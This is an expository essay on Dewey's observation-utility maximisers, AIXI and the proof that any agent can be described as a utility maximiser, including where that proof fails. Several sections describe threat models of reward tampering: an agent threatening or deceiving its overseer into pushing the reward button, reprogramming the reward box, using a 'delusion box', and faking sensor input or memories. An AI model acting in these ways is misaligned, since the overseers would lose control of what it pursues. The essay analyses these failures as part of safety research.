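# Dewey's observation-utility maximisers: can any agent be rewritten as a utility maximiser, and is the rewriting trivial?

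## Agents, interaction histories and expected utility

A utility function gives each possible outcome a score. An agent maximises that function when it always takes the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average score. Can every agent be described this way, and would the description be informative?

Much of the discussion about whether any agent can be rewritten as a utility maximiser goes back to Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), which defined a class of agents called observation-utility maximisers. In a draft of the paper, Dewey proved in a few lines that any agent can take this form. Critics replied that the proof only relabels what the agent was going to do anyway. Judging whether they are right requires fairly exact definitions of an agent, a history and a utility function.

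### The cycle of action and observation

The word "agent" implies little in this literature. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, apply it to any physical entity that someone wishes to view in terms of its perceptions and actions, which includes a chess program, a thermostat and a person. They write that what matters at first is "what it does, not necessarily what it thinks".

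The formal version used here comes from Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). In each cycle $k$, the agent produces an action $y_k$ and the environment responds with an observation $x_k$. The interaction history is the sequence $y_1x_1y_2x_2\ldots$ of these actions and observations. The notation $yx_{<k}$ means the history before cycle $k$, and $yx_{1:m}$ means a complete history of $m$ cycles.

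The agent function, also known as a policy, is the rule $A$ that gives the agent's next action for every possible interaction history:

$$y_k = A(yx_{<k})$$

We can picture $A$ as an enormous table that lists an action for every possible history, including histories that will never happen. The table doesn't show how the agent arrives at its actions. Russell and Subramanian distinguish an agent function such as $A$ from the agent program, which runs on a machine and produces the behaviour. Different programs can implement the same function, and for some functions no program on a given machine is fast enough.

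A history differs from a state, which is how the world is at one moment. In chess, different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so the same state can have different histories. Unlike a state, a history can never recur, because it gets longer with every step. Most work on learning agents uses states, but Hutter's framework uses complete histories, so it needs no assumption that the present moment contains everything relevant to the future. Much of the later dispute depends on that choice.

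The horizon is the number of steps $m$ over which the agent acts and is evaluated. Keeping it finite avoids some cases in which an agent has no best plan. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an agent that receives a payoff only once, the first time it takes a certain action, and the payoff is $1 - 1/t$ if it does so at step $t$. With no last step, this agent has no best plan, because waiting one more step always gives a slightly larger payoff but waiting forever gives none. If there is a last step $m$, the agent should act then.

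The last component is the world model, the probability distribution $P$ that the agent uses to predict how histories will continue. Given the history so far and a candidate action, $P$ assigns a probability to each possible next observation. These probabilities are the agent's own beliefs and may be wrong, so an agent with a bad world model can maximise expected utility perfectly and still do badly.

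### Expected utility

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens its definition of expected utility with a standard example: a person about to go for a long walk must decide whether to bring an umbrella. Suppose the walker puts the chance of rain at 30% and scores the four outcomes as follows.

| | Rain (30%) | Dry (70%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
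| Take the umbrella | 6 | 8 | 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0 |

The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Here the walker should take the umbrella. If the chance of rain were 20%, leaving it behind would have the higher expected utility, 8.0 against 7.6, even though the walker's utilities would be the same. Behaviour depends on both the utility function and the world model, so an observer who sees someone leave the house without an umbrella cannot tell from that alone whether they don't mind getting wet or expect sunshine.

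Now add an earlier cycle in which the walker can read a forecast. The forecast is "wet" 40% of the time, and rain then follows with probability 60%. When the forecast is "dry", rain follows with probability 10%. (These average out to the same 30%.) The easiest way to find the best plan is to start from the end:

- After a "wet" forecast, taking the umbrella is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.8 and leaving it is worth 4, so the walker takes it.
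- After a "dry" forecast, taking it is worth 7.8 and leaving it is worth 9, so it stays at home.
- Reading the forecast is therefore worth 0.4 × 6.8 + 0.6 × 9 = 8.12, against 7.4 for deciding blind.

Nothing in the utilities rewards the walker for being well informed. The forecast has value only because a later action can depend on it.

The general formula repeats this backward calculation for as many cycles as remain. Write $U$ for a utility function that assigns a number to a complete interaction history. In cycle $k$ the agent chooses

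$$y_k = \arg\max_{y_k}\sum_{x_k}\;\max_{y_{k+1}}\sum_{x_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{y_m}\sum_{x_m}\; U(yx_{1:m})\;P(x_{k:m}\mid yx_{<k},\,y_{k:m})$$

Each $\sum$ averages over the environment's possible next responses, weighted by the world model, and each $\max$ takes the value of the best next action, on the assumption that the agent will pick it after seeing the result. The two have to alternate in chronological order, just as the walker reads the forecast before choosing. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the action with the highest value rather than the value itself. This is Hutter's formula with $U$ in place of his sum of rewards.

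If the sets of actions and observations are finite, the horizon is finite and $P$ is computable, a computer could in principle always carry out the calculation. In practice, it soon becomes infeasible, because even two actions and two observations give more than a million complete histories of ten cycles.

### Rewards and utility functions

Hutter splits each observation into an ordinary part $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward $r_k$. In his example of an agent that plays chess repeatedly, the reward is 1 when the agent wins a game and 0 at all other times. The agent's task is to maximise the sum of its rewards over the horizon. An agent that looked only one step ahead would play badly, because almost every move brings a reward of 0.

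Confusingly, Hutter calls this sum the agent's utility. It is better to keep the words apart. A reward is a number that the agent receives at each step, as part of its observation. A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to a whole history, and nobody has to send the agent anything. The sum of rewards is one such rule:

$$U(yx_{1:m}) = r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_m$$

Every reward maximiser is also a utility maximiser. Not every utility maximiser is a reward maximiser, because a utility function can depend on anything in the interaction history, including the agent's own actions and the order of events, whether or not a reward came with them. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) describes several examples that Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had studied. One is a goal-seeking agent, which gains utility when its observations show that it has reached a goal. Another is a knowledge-seeking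 agent, which assigns more utility to histories it had thought less probable, and so seeks surprises.

An outside device could turn any of these agents back into a reward maximiser by computing $U$ and sending the agent the result as a reward at the last step. But the agent may be able to interfere with the channel that carries the reward. This is roughly the worry that led Dewey away from rewards. In Hibbard's summary of the argument, a reward maximiser will alter its environment to get the rewards, whether or not it does what its designers wanted the rewards to encourage.

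Replacing rewards with a utility function does not by itself remove the problem. Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it, and argued that the goal-seeking agent would use the box, as the reward maximiser would. The goal-seeking agent's utility depends on what it observes, and the box makes it easy to produce observations that give high utility.

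### AIXI

Dewey builds on AIXI, the idealised reward maximiser that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI uses the formula above, with the sum of rewards as $U$ and a mixture of every environment that a computer program could simulate as the world model. A program of length $\ell$ bits starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. AIXI learns by discarding the programs that would have produced different observations from the ones it receives. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the whole definition in one line.

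AIXI is optimal only on average. According to Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments using AIXI's weights, though another agent may do better in a particular environment. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but some programs approximate it, and by 2012 one of them had learned to play tic-tac-toe and Pacman without knowing the rules in advance. AIXI's hypotheses include only computable environments, and AIXI is not computable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI itself. Genewein and colleagues cite recent work that extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment.

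Wyeth and Hutter note that AIXI covers only agents that maximise an external reward signal, and they extend it to a wide class of utility functions over histories. Dewey made the same basic change in 2011. He kept the interaction cycle and the world model but replaced the rewards with a general utility function $U$.

### Three meanings of "has a utility function"

Saying that an agent has a utility function can mean that the function is inside the agent, that the agent behaves as if it had one, or that a designer uses one to score the agent. Arguments about Dewey's proof quickly go wrong when people confuse these meanings.

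Russell and Subramanian use "utility function" in the designer's sense. Their function assigns a number to the sequence of states that the environment passes through, and defines the problem that the designer has to solve. They describe it as "external to the agent and its environment". Some agents may contain an explicit copy of it, but they need not. Their running example is a machine that sorts mail by reading handwritten or printed zip codes. The designer wants accurate sorting, few rejected letters and no jams, and can score any machine on those terms, including one that falls far short of the maximum. They define a perfectly rational agent as one whose agent function gets the highest possible expected score, and argue that no program can reach that standard for tournament chess on an ordinary personal computer.

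The claim that an agent contains a utility function is about its mechanism. It means that the agent's program represents $U$ and uses it to select actions, which can only be checked by inspecting the program. Even when the claim is true, the agent's behaviour may not match the utility function. Russell and Subramanian mention a kind of chess program that would eventually find the right move but might take $10^{50}$ times too long. Such a program can have a good utility function and still lose every game on time.

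The as-if claim is only about behaviour. It holds when some expected-utility maximiser, with some $U$ and some world model, would have the same agent function. For example, suppose a robot follows the walker's plan as three written instructions: read the forecast, take the umbrella if the forecast is wet, and leave it if the forecast is dry. The robot would act exactly as the expected-utility maximiser does, even though it contains no utilities.

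Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about which of these two readings decision theory should use. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic interpretation, on which utilities and degrees of belief are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent an agent's preferences. Philosophers typically prefer the mentalistic reading, while the behavioural reading is still common among economists. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that philosophers should side with the economists, even if they want to explain choices in terms of ordinary beliefs and desires. The best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that a utility function can represent any preferences that satisfy certain consistency conditions. By itself, it supports only the claim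 that an agent with such preferences chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.

Dewey's proof also concerns the as-if claim. For any agent function $A$, it constructs a $U$ that an agent maximises by behaving as $A$ does. The proof applies equally to the robot with the card and to a walker who does the sums.

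## How Dewey turns any agent into a utility maximiser

*Learning What to Value*, Dewey's six-page conference paper, is about what goals people should give to a machine far more intelligent than they are. He starts from the "intelligence explosion", the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 theory that such machines would repeatedly improve themselves. How well human values fared after that would depend on the machines' goals. Dewey argues that rewards are a bad way to set those goals, and proposes agents that learn and maximise a utility function instead. The proof about rewriting agents is incidental to this argument and appears only in the draft.

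### Why a reward maximiser would seize its rewards

The designers of a reward maximiser try to make rewards arrive when the agent does what they want. But the formula that picks the agent's actions contains only the rewards, so rewards obtained in any other way count just as much.

Dewey titled an appendix to his draft "Ultraintelligent Reward Maximizers Behave Badly". Anja Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, illustrates the problem with a man called Bob, who rewards the agent by pushing a button. A sufficiently smart agent will work out that it doesn't have to further Bob's goals. It can threaten or deceive him into pushing the button, or get someone else to replace him. Automating Bob's job doesn't help much, because the agent may be able to reprogram the box that computes the reward. While the agent is weak, helping Bob may well be the easiest way to get rewards, so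 he will see nothing wrong until the agent is capable enough to have better options.

Ring and Orseau's argument about the delusion box, which Hibbard summarises, puts rough numbers on this. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let $r$ be the average reward per step that it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. The maximum reward is 1. Trying to use the box is worth at least $p$ per step, since the box, if it exists, always delivers the maximum. Leaving it alone is worth at most $rp + (1-p)$. The agent will therefore prefer the box once

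$$p > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

For an agent that can earn 0.9 by honest work, the threshold is about 91%. Exploration can bring $p$ as close to 1 as needed, so even a very successful honest agent ends up using the box. Hibbard cautions that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs.

### From rewards to a utility function

Dewey's formula for an observation-utility maximiser, or O-maximiser for short, uses $U$ in place of the rewards:

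$$y_k = \arg\max_{y_k}\sum_{x_k\,yx_{k+1:m}} U(yx_{1:m})\;P(yx_{1:m}\mid yx_{<k}\,y_k)$$

This formula sums over the agent's own later actions as well as the observations, so $P$ has to predict both. The formula in the previous section alternates sums and maxima instead. The two formulas give the same answer if $P$ predicts that the agent will keep choosing the best action.

Dewey credits earlier work by Nick Hay at the University of Auckland. Hay's *Optimal Agents* (2005) attaches utility to an "effect", which can be any variable in the world that the designer cares about. For a thermostat, the effect might be the room's temperature over time, and the utility might be minus the sum of squared differences from the target. With a target of 20 degrees, temperatures of 19, 20 and 22 would score −1 − 0 − 4 = −5.

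Usually the agent can't observe the effect directly and has to infer it from its record of actions and observations. A complete history therefore has the expected utility

$$\sum_e U(e)\,P(e\mid yx_{1:m})$$

where $e$ ranges over the possible effects. A reward maximiser is the special case in which the effect is the sequence of rewards. Nothing then needs inferring, because the rewards are already in the history. Hay objected that people don't build machines in order for the machines to receive rewards. Rewards get people what they want only if something in the environment firmly ties the reward signal to the things they care about, and if the tie is imperfect, the agent will in general not achieve them.

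Dewey's draft had the same structure, with "outcomes" in place of effects. Curt Welch, a participant in an online discussion of the draft in April 2011, pointed out that summing over the outcomes leaves a fixed function of the history. Leaving the outcomes out doesn't change what the agent does, and the formula above omits them. A designer who cares about the temperature can still build the inference into $U$.

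### Would the agent tamper with its utility function?

Welch also thought the change achieved nothing. A machine that maximises $U$ must contain hardware that calculates $U$, and a clever enough agent could modify that hardware just as it could reprogram the box that computes Bob's rewards.

Dewey's agent evaluates its options with its current utility function. Suppose that $U$ is 1 if the agent wins a chess match and 0 otherwise. If the agent leaves $U$ alone, it will play to win, and it expects an 80% chance of success. If it rewrites $U$ so that every result scores 1, it will have no reason to play well afterwards, and its chance of winning falls to 10%. Under the current $U$, leaving the function alone has an expected utility of 0.8, and rewriting it has an expected utility of 0.1. Rewriting would score 1 under the new function, but the agent doesn't use that function to decide.

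Dewey applies the same reasoning to the agent's memories. The agent could plant a false memory of victory to make its later self believe it had won. But its present $U$ would still give a low score to a future in which the agent loses and then remembers winning.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into a theorem. In their model, the agent can choose a new utility function with each action. They proved that this freedom is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of a change and judges them by its current utility function. An agent that doesn't anticipate the consequences has no reason to avoid a harmful change. An agent that judges the future by whatever function it will have by then does best to adopt one that gives every outcome the top score. Heinisch had already found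 that an agent which evaluates everything by its final utility function will tamper whenever it gets the chance. Dewey's formula uses the current $U$ by construction, but whether the agent anticipates the consequences depends on how good $P$ is.

Sensors are a harder case, because an agent whose $U$ depends on observations might do well by holding a picture of a won game in front of its camera. Dewey replies that the history will contain evidence of the trick, and that a properly designed $U$ gives little weight to observations from sensors the agent has interfered with. The designer therefore has to build this safeguard into $U$, which the argument about rewriting $U$ does not require. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, which uses the delusion box, has no such safeguard in its utility function.

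Hibbard suggests designing a better function by having the agent first infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then compute utility from the state of the environment in that model. An agent that had tampered with its camera would know from its own actions that the picture was fake, and in its model the game would still be lost. Hibbard gives two examples but no general proof. The designers also have to describe what they care about in terms that will match a model the agent hasn't learned yet.

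### Learning the utility function

Few designers could write down a $U$ that captures everything people care about. Dewey's main proposal is therefore a value learner, an agent that is uncertain about the right utility function and treats its experience as evidence about which one is right. Hay had listed this idea as a direction for research in 2005. The agent scores each complete history by $\sum_U U(yx_{1:m})\,P(U\mid yx_{1:m})$, the average over candidate functions weighted by their probability given that history. In *value loading*, Dewey gives the example of an AI that completely trusts its programmers to tell it whether cake is better than death. Suppose it starts out undecided, and each candidate function gives 1 to the better option and 0 to the other. If the AI acts without asking, it scores 0.5 whichever it serves. If it asks first and does as the programmers say, it scores 1,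 so it has a reason to ask. The scheme is vulnerable if the agent can influence the evidence, for instance by getting the programmers to give the answer that is easiest to satisfy. Because the weighted average depends only on the history, it is a utility function over histories, and a value learner is still an O-maximiser.

### The proof

The proof takes any agent function $A$ and builds a utility function out of it. The matching utility, $U_A$, checks a complete history action by action against what $A$ would have done:

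$$U_A(yx_{1:m}) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y_n = A(yx_{<n}) \text{ for every } n = 1,\ldots,m\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose an agent that maximises $U_A$ has reached the last step, and every action so far has matched $A$. If the agent takes the action that $A$ would take, the complete history scores 1 whatever the final observation is. Any other action guarantees a score of 0, so the agent does what $A$ would do.

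One step earlier, the action that $A$ would take keeps the history matching, whatever the environment sends back, and the agent will match again at the last step, so that action is worth 1. Every other action is worth 0, because a single mismatch reduces the score of the whole history to 0. The same argument works for each earlier step, back to the beginning. The history there is empty and contains no mismatch, so the agent acts as $A$ would at every step.

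The world model $P$ hardly matters here, because an action that scores 1 after every possible observation has an expected utility of 1 whatever probabilities $P$ assigns. The proof does not require the environment to be predictable or $P$ to be accurate, though it does have some other conditions.

Consider an agent that acts for two steps, whose actions and observations are each 0 or 1. It first outputs 0, then copies the observation it receives. A complete history has the form $y_1x_1y_2x_2$, so there are 2⁴ = 16 of them. A history matches the agent if $y_1 = 0$ and $y_2 = x_1$. Each observation can be 0 or 1, so four histories match: 0000, 0001, 0110 and 0111. These have utility 1 and the other twelve have utility 0.

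The table gives the expected utility of each action for an agent that maximises this function.

| Step | History so far | Value of action 0 | Value of action 1 | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| 2 | 11 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| 1 | none | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent expects to observe 1 with probability 70% after outputting 0. The expected utility of action 0 at step 1 is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 = 1. If the probability were 5%, it would be 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1, which is also 1. Action 1 has expected utility 0 either way. The maximiser therefore outputs 0, waits for the observation and copies it, as the original agent does.

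The ties occur after histories that begin with the wrong action. The maximiser would never produce such a history, but the ties are a gap in the proof if it is meant to cover every history that $A$ covers.

Everitt and colleagues use a close variant of the matching utility that scores actions one at a time to show that an agent free to choose its next utility function can change its own policy in any way.

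### What the proof was for

Dewey argued in the appendix that all reward maximisers share a characteristic pattern of behaviour. He wrote that it would be convenient to show the same for O-maximisers, and he included the proof in his draft to explain why he couldn't. The proof shows that "the set of O-maximizers coincides with the set of all agents", so any behaviour common to all O-maximisers would have to be common to every agent, including one that outputs 0 forever.

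This also means that Dewey's arguments about tampering can only be about the kinds of utility function that a sensible designer would choose. For example, suppose an agent covers its own camera at the first opportunity. Under the matching utility function, covering the camera is the only way to get a score of 1, so an O-maximiser with that function will do it. Tim Tyler, who quoted the passage in the April 2011 discussion, took it to imply that if any agent can avoid this sort of tampering, an O-maximiser can.

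Welch objected that the same trick works for reward maximisers if the agent gets a reward of 1 for each action that matches $A$ and 0 for each one that doesn't. But the matching utility is part of the agent, so we can define it as we please, whereas rewards come from the environment. Someone has to build a device that delivers them, and the agent has to expect the device to keep doing so. If the agent finds a surer way to collect the rewards than acting as $A$ does, it will take it. The pattern that Dewey described for reward maximisers therefore still holds.

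The published paper does not contain the proof. It also drops the short name "O-maximizer" and calls these agents observation-utility maximizers.

### Why not use a constant utility function?

An even quicker way to make every agent a utility maximiser is to let $U$ be 0 for all histories. Every action then has an expected utility of 0, so whatever an agent does is optimal.

The same difficulty arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program tries to infer an expert's reward function from the expert's behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, that set always includes the function that is zero everywhere, which is useless as an answer because it fits all experts equally well.

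The matching utility makes far fewer agents optimal. In the two-step example, an agent function specifies one action for step 1 and one for each of the four histories that could precede step 2, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible agent functions. All 32 are optimal under the constant utility function, but only four are optimal under the matching utility, provided that the world model gives both observations nonzero probability. All four output 0 and then copy the observation. They differ only in what they would do after outputting 1 first, which they never do.

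We can't predict anything about an agent from knowing only that it maximises a constant function. The matching utility does let us predict every action the agent will take, but we need to know $A$ before we can write that function down.

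## Conditions under which the proof holds

Dewey meant his proof to cover any agent, but it is only a few lines long and doesn't deal with agents that make mistakes, stop early or choose at random. The matching utility fails in several of these cases. Small changes repair most of the failures, and the main exception is agents that choose at random. Most of the calculations below follow from Dewey's definitions and don't come from a published source.

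### Agents that doubt themselves

The proof assumes that the agent will choose the best action at later steps, as in Hutter's alternating formula. With Dewey's own formula, $P$ may predict that the agent will choose a worse one.

Suppose the history has matched $A$ so far. Under Dewey's formula, the action that $A$ would take is worth $c$, the probability that all later actions will match too. Every other action is worth 0. The maximiser therefore does what $A$ would do as long as $c$ is greater than 0.

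Take the agent that outputs 0 and then copies its observation. Suppose its world model gives a 70% chance of observing 1, and predicts that the agent will copy a 1 correctly half the time and a 0 only a quarter of the time. Then

$$c = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.425$$

Outputting 0 is worth 0.425 instead of 1, which is still positive. Even very small positive values are enough. An agent that expects each of its actions to match $A$'s with probability 99% has a $c$ of about 0.00004 at the start of a thousand steps, and it still acts as $A$ would.

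If $c$ is exactly 0, all actions tie, and the formula doesn't determine which one the agent takes. This would happen if the copying agent were certain that it would output the opposite of whatever it observed. The belief would be false, because after a matching first step copying scores 1 and inverting scores 0, so a maximiser would copy. But if the agent breaks the tie at step 1 by outputting 1, it never reaches the situation that would prove the belief false.

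The problem doesn't arise if the world model correctly treats the agent as a maximiser, because $c$ is then always 1.

### After a mistake

Once the maximiser makes a wrong move, the matching utility is 0 whatever happens, so it has no preference between actions, as in the two-step example. This matters only if the maximiser can make errors, as a robot can when a motor slips or someone pushes it. If each action has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, there is a 63% chance of at least one error within a hundred steps.

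For the original agent, by contrast, $A$ lists an action for every history, including those that contain mistakes. A thermostat that once switched the heating on too late will go on regulating the temperature, whereas a maximiser of its matching utility might leave the heating on permanently after the same mistake.

A stricter definition of an optimal policy doesn't help. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) calls a policy optimal only if it attains the highest possible value after every history, including those it would never produce. $A$ meets this definition, as does every other policy that agrees with $A$ until the first mistake, because the highest possible value after a mistake is 0.

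It works better to score the actions separately. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, did this when he used the construction to argue that maximising expected utility doesn't by itself imply having goals. The per-step matching utility adds one unit for each action that agrees with $A$:

$$V_A(yx_{1:m}) = \sum_{n=1}^{m}\,[\,y_n = A(yx_{<n})\,]$$

The square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. A mistake now reduces the utility by one unit, and the agent can still earn the later units. If the run has a fixed number of steps and the agent plans with the alternating formula, then after a mistake it immediately goes back to doing what $A$ would do.

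*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) has a version with penalties, for agents whose actions depend on the current state instead of the whole history. Any action the original policy might take scores 0, and any other action scores −1. If the original policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal policy.

When every run has $m$ steps, the penalty version applied to histories is equivalent to Shah's. The total penalty is $V_A - m$, and subtracting the same number from every history's value doesn't change which action is best. If some runs are shorter than others, the number subtracted varies between histories, which can change the best action.

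### Agents that can quit

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) had already published a related construction in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. One of them pointed out that in Shah's version, an agent might take the wrong action now to stay in the game and collect more units later.

Suppose a run lasts at most three steps, and $A$ quits at step 1, which ends the run. $A$ also specifies what the agent does if it is still running at step 2. Suppose it then works until the end. Quitting at step 1 scores 1. Staying scores 0 at step 1, but the agent can then match $A$ at steps 2 and 3, for a total of 2. The maximiser therefore stays, so it doesn't behave as $A$ does.

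The example depends on those unused entries in $A$. If $A$ would quit at every opportunity, an agent that stayed at step 1 could match $A$ only once, because matching would mean quitting, which ends the run. Quitting at once and quitting later would both score 1, so the maximiser would be indifferent between them.

Giving later units less weight helps if the discount is steep enough. Let $g$ be the discount factor, so that the units at steps 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1, $g$ and $g^2$. Quitting still scores 1, and staying scores $g + g^2$. Staying is better when

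$$g + g^2 > 1, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad g > \frac{\sqrt{5}-1}{2} \approx 0.618$$

At $g = 0.9$, staying scores 1.71. With more steps remaining, staying gains more, and the threshold falls towards 0.5.

So let the weights halve at each step: 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. In the example, quitting now scores 1 and staying scores 3/4. In any finite run, each weight is larger than all the later ones put together, so the agent can never make up for a mismatch now by matching later.

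Halving the weights also handles mistakes, since a matching action still adds utility after an earlier mismatch. It also keeps the agent matching now even if it doubts that it will match later. Under Shah's version, with three steps and no quitting, an agent might expect to deviate twice if it matches now and to match twice if it deviates now. By Dewey's formula, matching would then be worth 1 and deviating 2, so the agent would deviate. With halving weights the values are 1 and 3/4, so it matches.

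Other changes solve only part of the problem. The person who raised the objection suggested giving the agent nothing after its first deviation. That removes the reason to stay, but it again leaves the agent indifferent after a mistake. The penalty version handles both quitting and mistakes, because quitting scores 0 while staying scores −1, and each further deviation after a mistake still subtracts a unit. However, an agent may still deviate if it expects more penalties after matching than after deviating.

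| Scoring rule | After an earlier mistake | When $A$ quits at step 1 | If the agent expects to deviate later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if every action matches, otherwise 0 | Indifferent | Quits | Indifferent if it is certain to deviate |
| 1 for each match | Returns to $A$ | Stays | May deviate now |
| 1 for each match before the first deviation | Indifferent | Quits | Follows $A$ |
| −1 for each deviation | Returns to $A$ | Quits | May deviate now |
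| Each match counts half as much as one a step earlier | Returns to $A$ | Quits | Follows $A$ |

Shah replied that he had been assuming an infinite horizon with no way for the run to end. Then his version works with any discount factor below 1, provided that the agent trusts itself to follow the best plan. It doesn't work without discounting, because an agent that deviates once and then matches forever has the same infinite total as one that always matches. If the horizon is infinite but the agent can quit, halving the weights at each step isn't enough, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to exactly 1 and the agent is indifferent. Weights that fall to a third at each step are enough, because all the later units together are worth only half of the present one.

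The proof assumes that histories that stop early have a utility, but Dewey's $U$ applies to complete histories of $m$ steps. Wyeth and Hutter had to extend utility functions to these shorter histories because some hypotheses in AIXI's world model predict only the beginning of a history. No algorithm can identify and remove all of these hypotheses. Under them, the probabilities of the possible next observations can sum to less than one, and the missing probability is often interpreted as the agent's chance of dying.

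In a "perilous" environment, an agent has two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the run before the agent gets it. If successive rewards are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always choosing action 1 has an expected value of 1, and always choosing action 2 has an expected value of 2/3. An agent that always chooses action 2 therefore doesn't maximise its rewards, but it does maximise its matching utility if a history scores 1 when its actions match the agent's until the run ends.

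If every incomplete run scored 0 instead, an agent that was certain to quit would get 0 whatever it did, and the maximiser would again be indifferent. With halving weights, the unit for an action has to count even if the run ends before the next observation. Otherwise the maximiser might deviate from $A$ to keep the run going. For example, if $A$'s next action has a 60% chance of ending an otherwise long run and deviating is safe, matching is worth about 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and deviating about 1.

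### Agents that act at random

Dewey defines an agent by a rule that always gives the same action after the same history, which excludes agents that choose actions by tossing a coin. The result extends to such agents only in a weak sense.

Suppose an agent chooses action $a$ with probability $q$ and action $b$ otherwise, and that the two have expected utilities $u_a$ and $u_b$. The agent's own expected utility is

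$$q\,u_a + (1-q)\,u_b$$

This average is at most the larger of $u_a$ and $u_b$. If $q$ is strictly between 0 and 1, the average reaches that maximum only when $u_a = u_b$, and then an agent that always chose $a$ would do just as well. A utility function can therefore make a randomising agent optimal, but never the only optimal agent. For example, if a player who picks rock, paper and scissors with equal probability maximises some utility function, a player who always picks rock maximises it too.

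*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* allows policies to randomise, but notes that every environment has a deterministic optimal policy. The penalty version of the matching utility loses the probabilities with which the original agent acts. Every policy that takes only actions the original might take is optimal under it. An agent that outputs 0 with probability 99% and 1 with probability 1% gets the same utility function as an agent with the odds reversed.

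Rewarding histories that contain the right proportion of each action doesn't help, because a history records only which actions were taken, not their probabilities. An agent that read its actions from a fixed list with the same proportions would score at least as well.

Random behaviour is common enough that the theory has to account for it. *Why Be Random?* (2021), a philosophy article on when it makes sense to act randomly, notes that rational behaviour in people, animals and artificial agents often looks random. Bayesian decision theory, however, justifies randomising essentially only as a way to break ties. The article gives two rationales for randomising, one of which is that a source of randomness provably helps an agent with limited memory, even one that can work out the best course of action effortlessly.

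Suppose a driver has to go straight on at one junction and turn at the next. The junctions look identical, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns, he turns too early, and if he always goes straight on, he never turns. Tossing a coin at each junction gets him there a quarter of the time. An O-maximiser has the complete history, so it would know which junction it was at and wouldn't need the coin. Tossing the coin is sensible given the driver's memory, but no utility function over histories makes it the only optimal policy.

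The proof covers randomising agents if their random bits count as observations. In the two-step example, the agent copies whatever it observes. If it observes a fair coin toss, its second action is as random as the coin, and the matching utility still reproduces the agent's behaviour exactly. The agent must receive a random bit before taking the action that depends on it. Dewey's cycle begins with an action, so an agent that randomises from the start needs a dummy action first.

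A defender of the proof in an online discussion limited it to computable agents, and denied that a real machine could contain an uncomputable source of random numbers. This covers programs that use pseudorandom numbers, which a fixed rule generates from a starting number called the seed. If the seed is part of the program, the agent is deterministic. A generator driven by radioactive decay isn't deterministic, at least on the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, so its output would have to go into the history as an observation. An outsider who can't see that output can't check whether the agent's actions fit the utility function.

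### Computability

If the sets of actions and observations are finite and the horizon is finite, $A$ is a finite table, so some program computes it. The matching utility is also computable, since checking a history only requires running $A$ at each step.

If the history has no last step, the matching utility isn't computable even when $A$ is. A program can only ever read part of an infinite history, and a later action might not match, so it can never confirm that the history scores 1. The discounted per-step versions avoid this problem because a program can compute the score to any accuracy by reading far enough. If each step's weight is a third of the previous one, for example, all the steps after the first 20 together add less than a billionth of the first step's weight.

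The same difference appears in Wyeth and Hutter's condition for an optimal policy to exist. They require utility to be continuous, meaning roughly that histories with a long enough common beginning have nearly the same utility. The discounted versions satisfy this. The original matching utility doesn't, because a single mismatch lowers the score from 1 to 0, even if it happens at step one billion. It still has an optimal policy, since $A$ is certain to score 1.

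Even with a computable utility function and a computable world model, there is also no general method for finding an action with exactly the highest value. A real number is computable if a program can produce it to any accuracy. Suppose two actions have expected utilities that both begin 0.5000. If the values differ, computing more digits will eventually show which is larger, but if they are exactly equal, a program that keeps computing until it finds a difference will never stop.

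The proof avoids this difficulty when the agent plans with the alternating formula and the history has matched so far, because the values are then exactly 1 and 0. With Dewey's formula, the computer has to tell whether $c$ is greater than 0, which it may never be able to do if $c$ is 0. Halving the weights also helps, because in a finite run the right action's value is higher than any other's by at least the weight of the last step. Computing each value to within a third of that weight is therefore enough.

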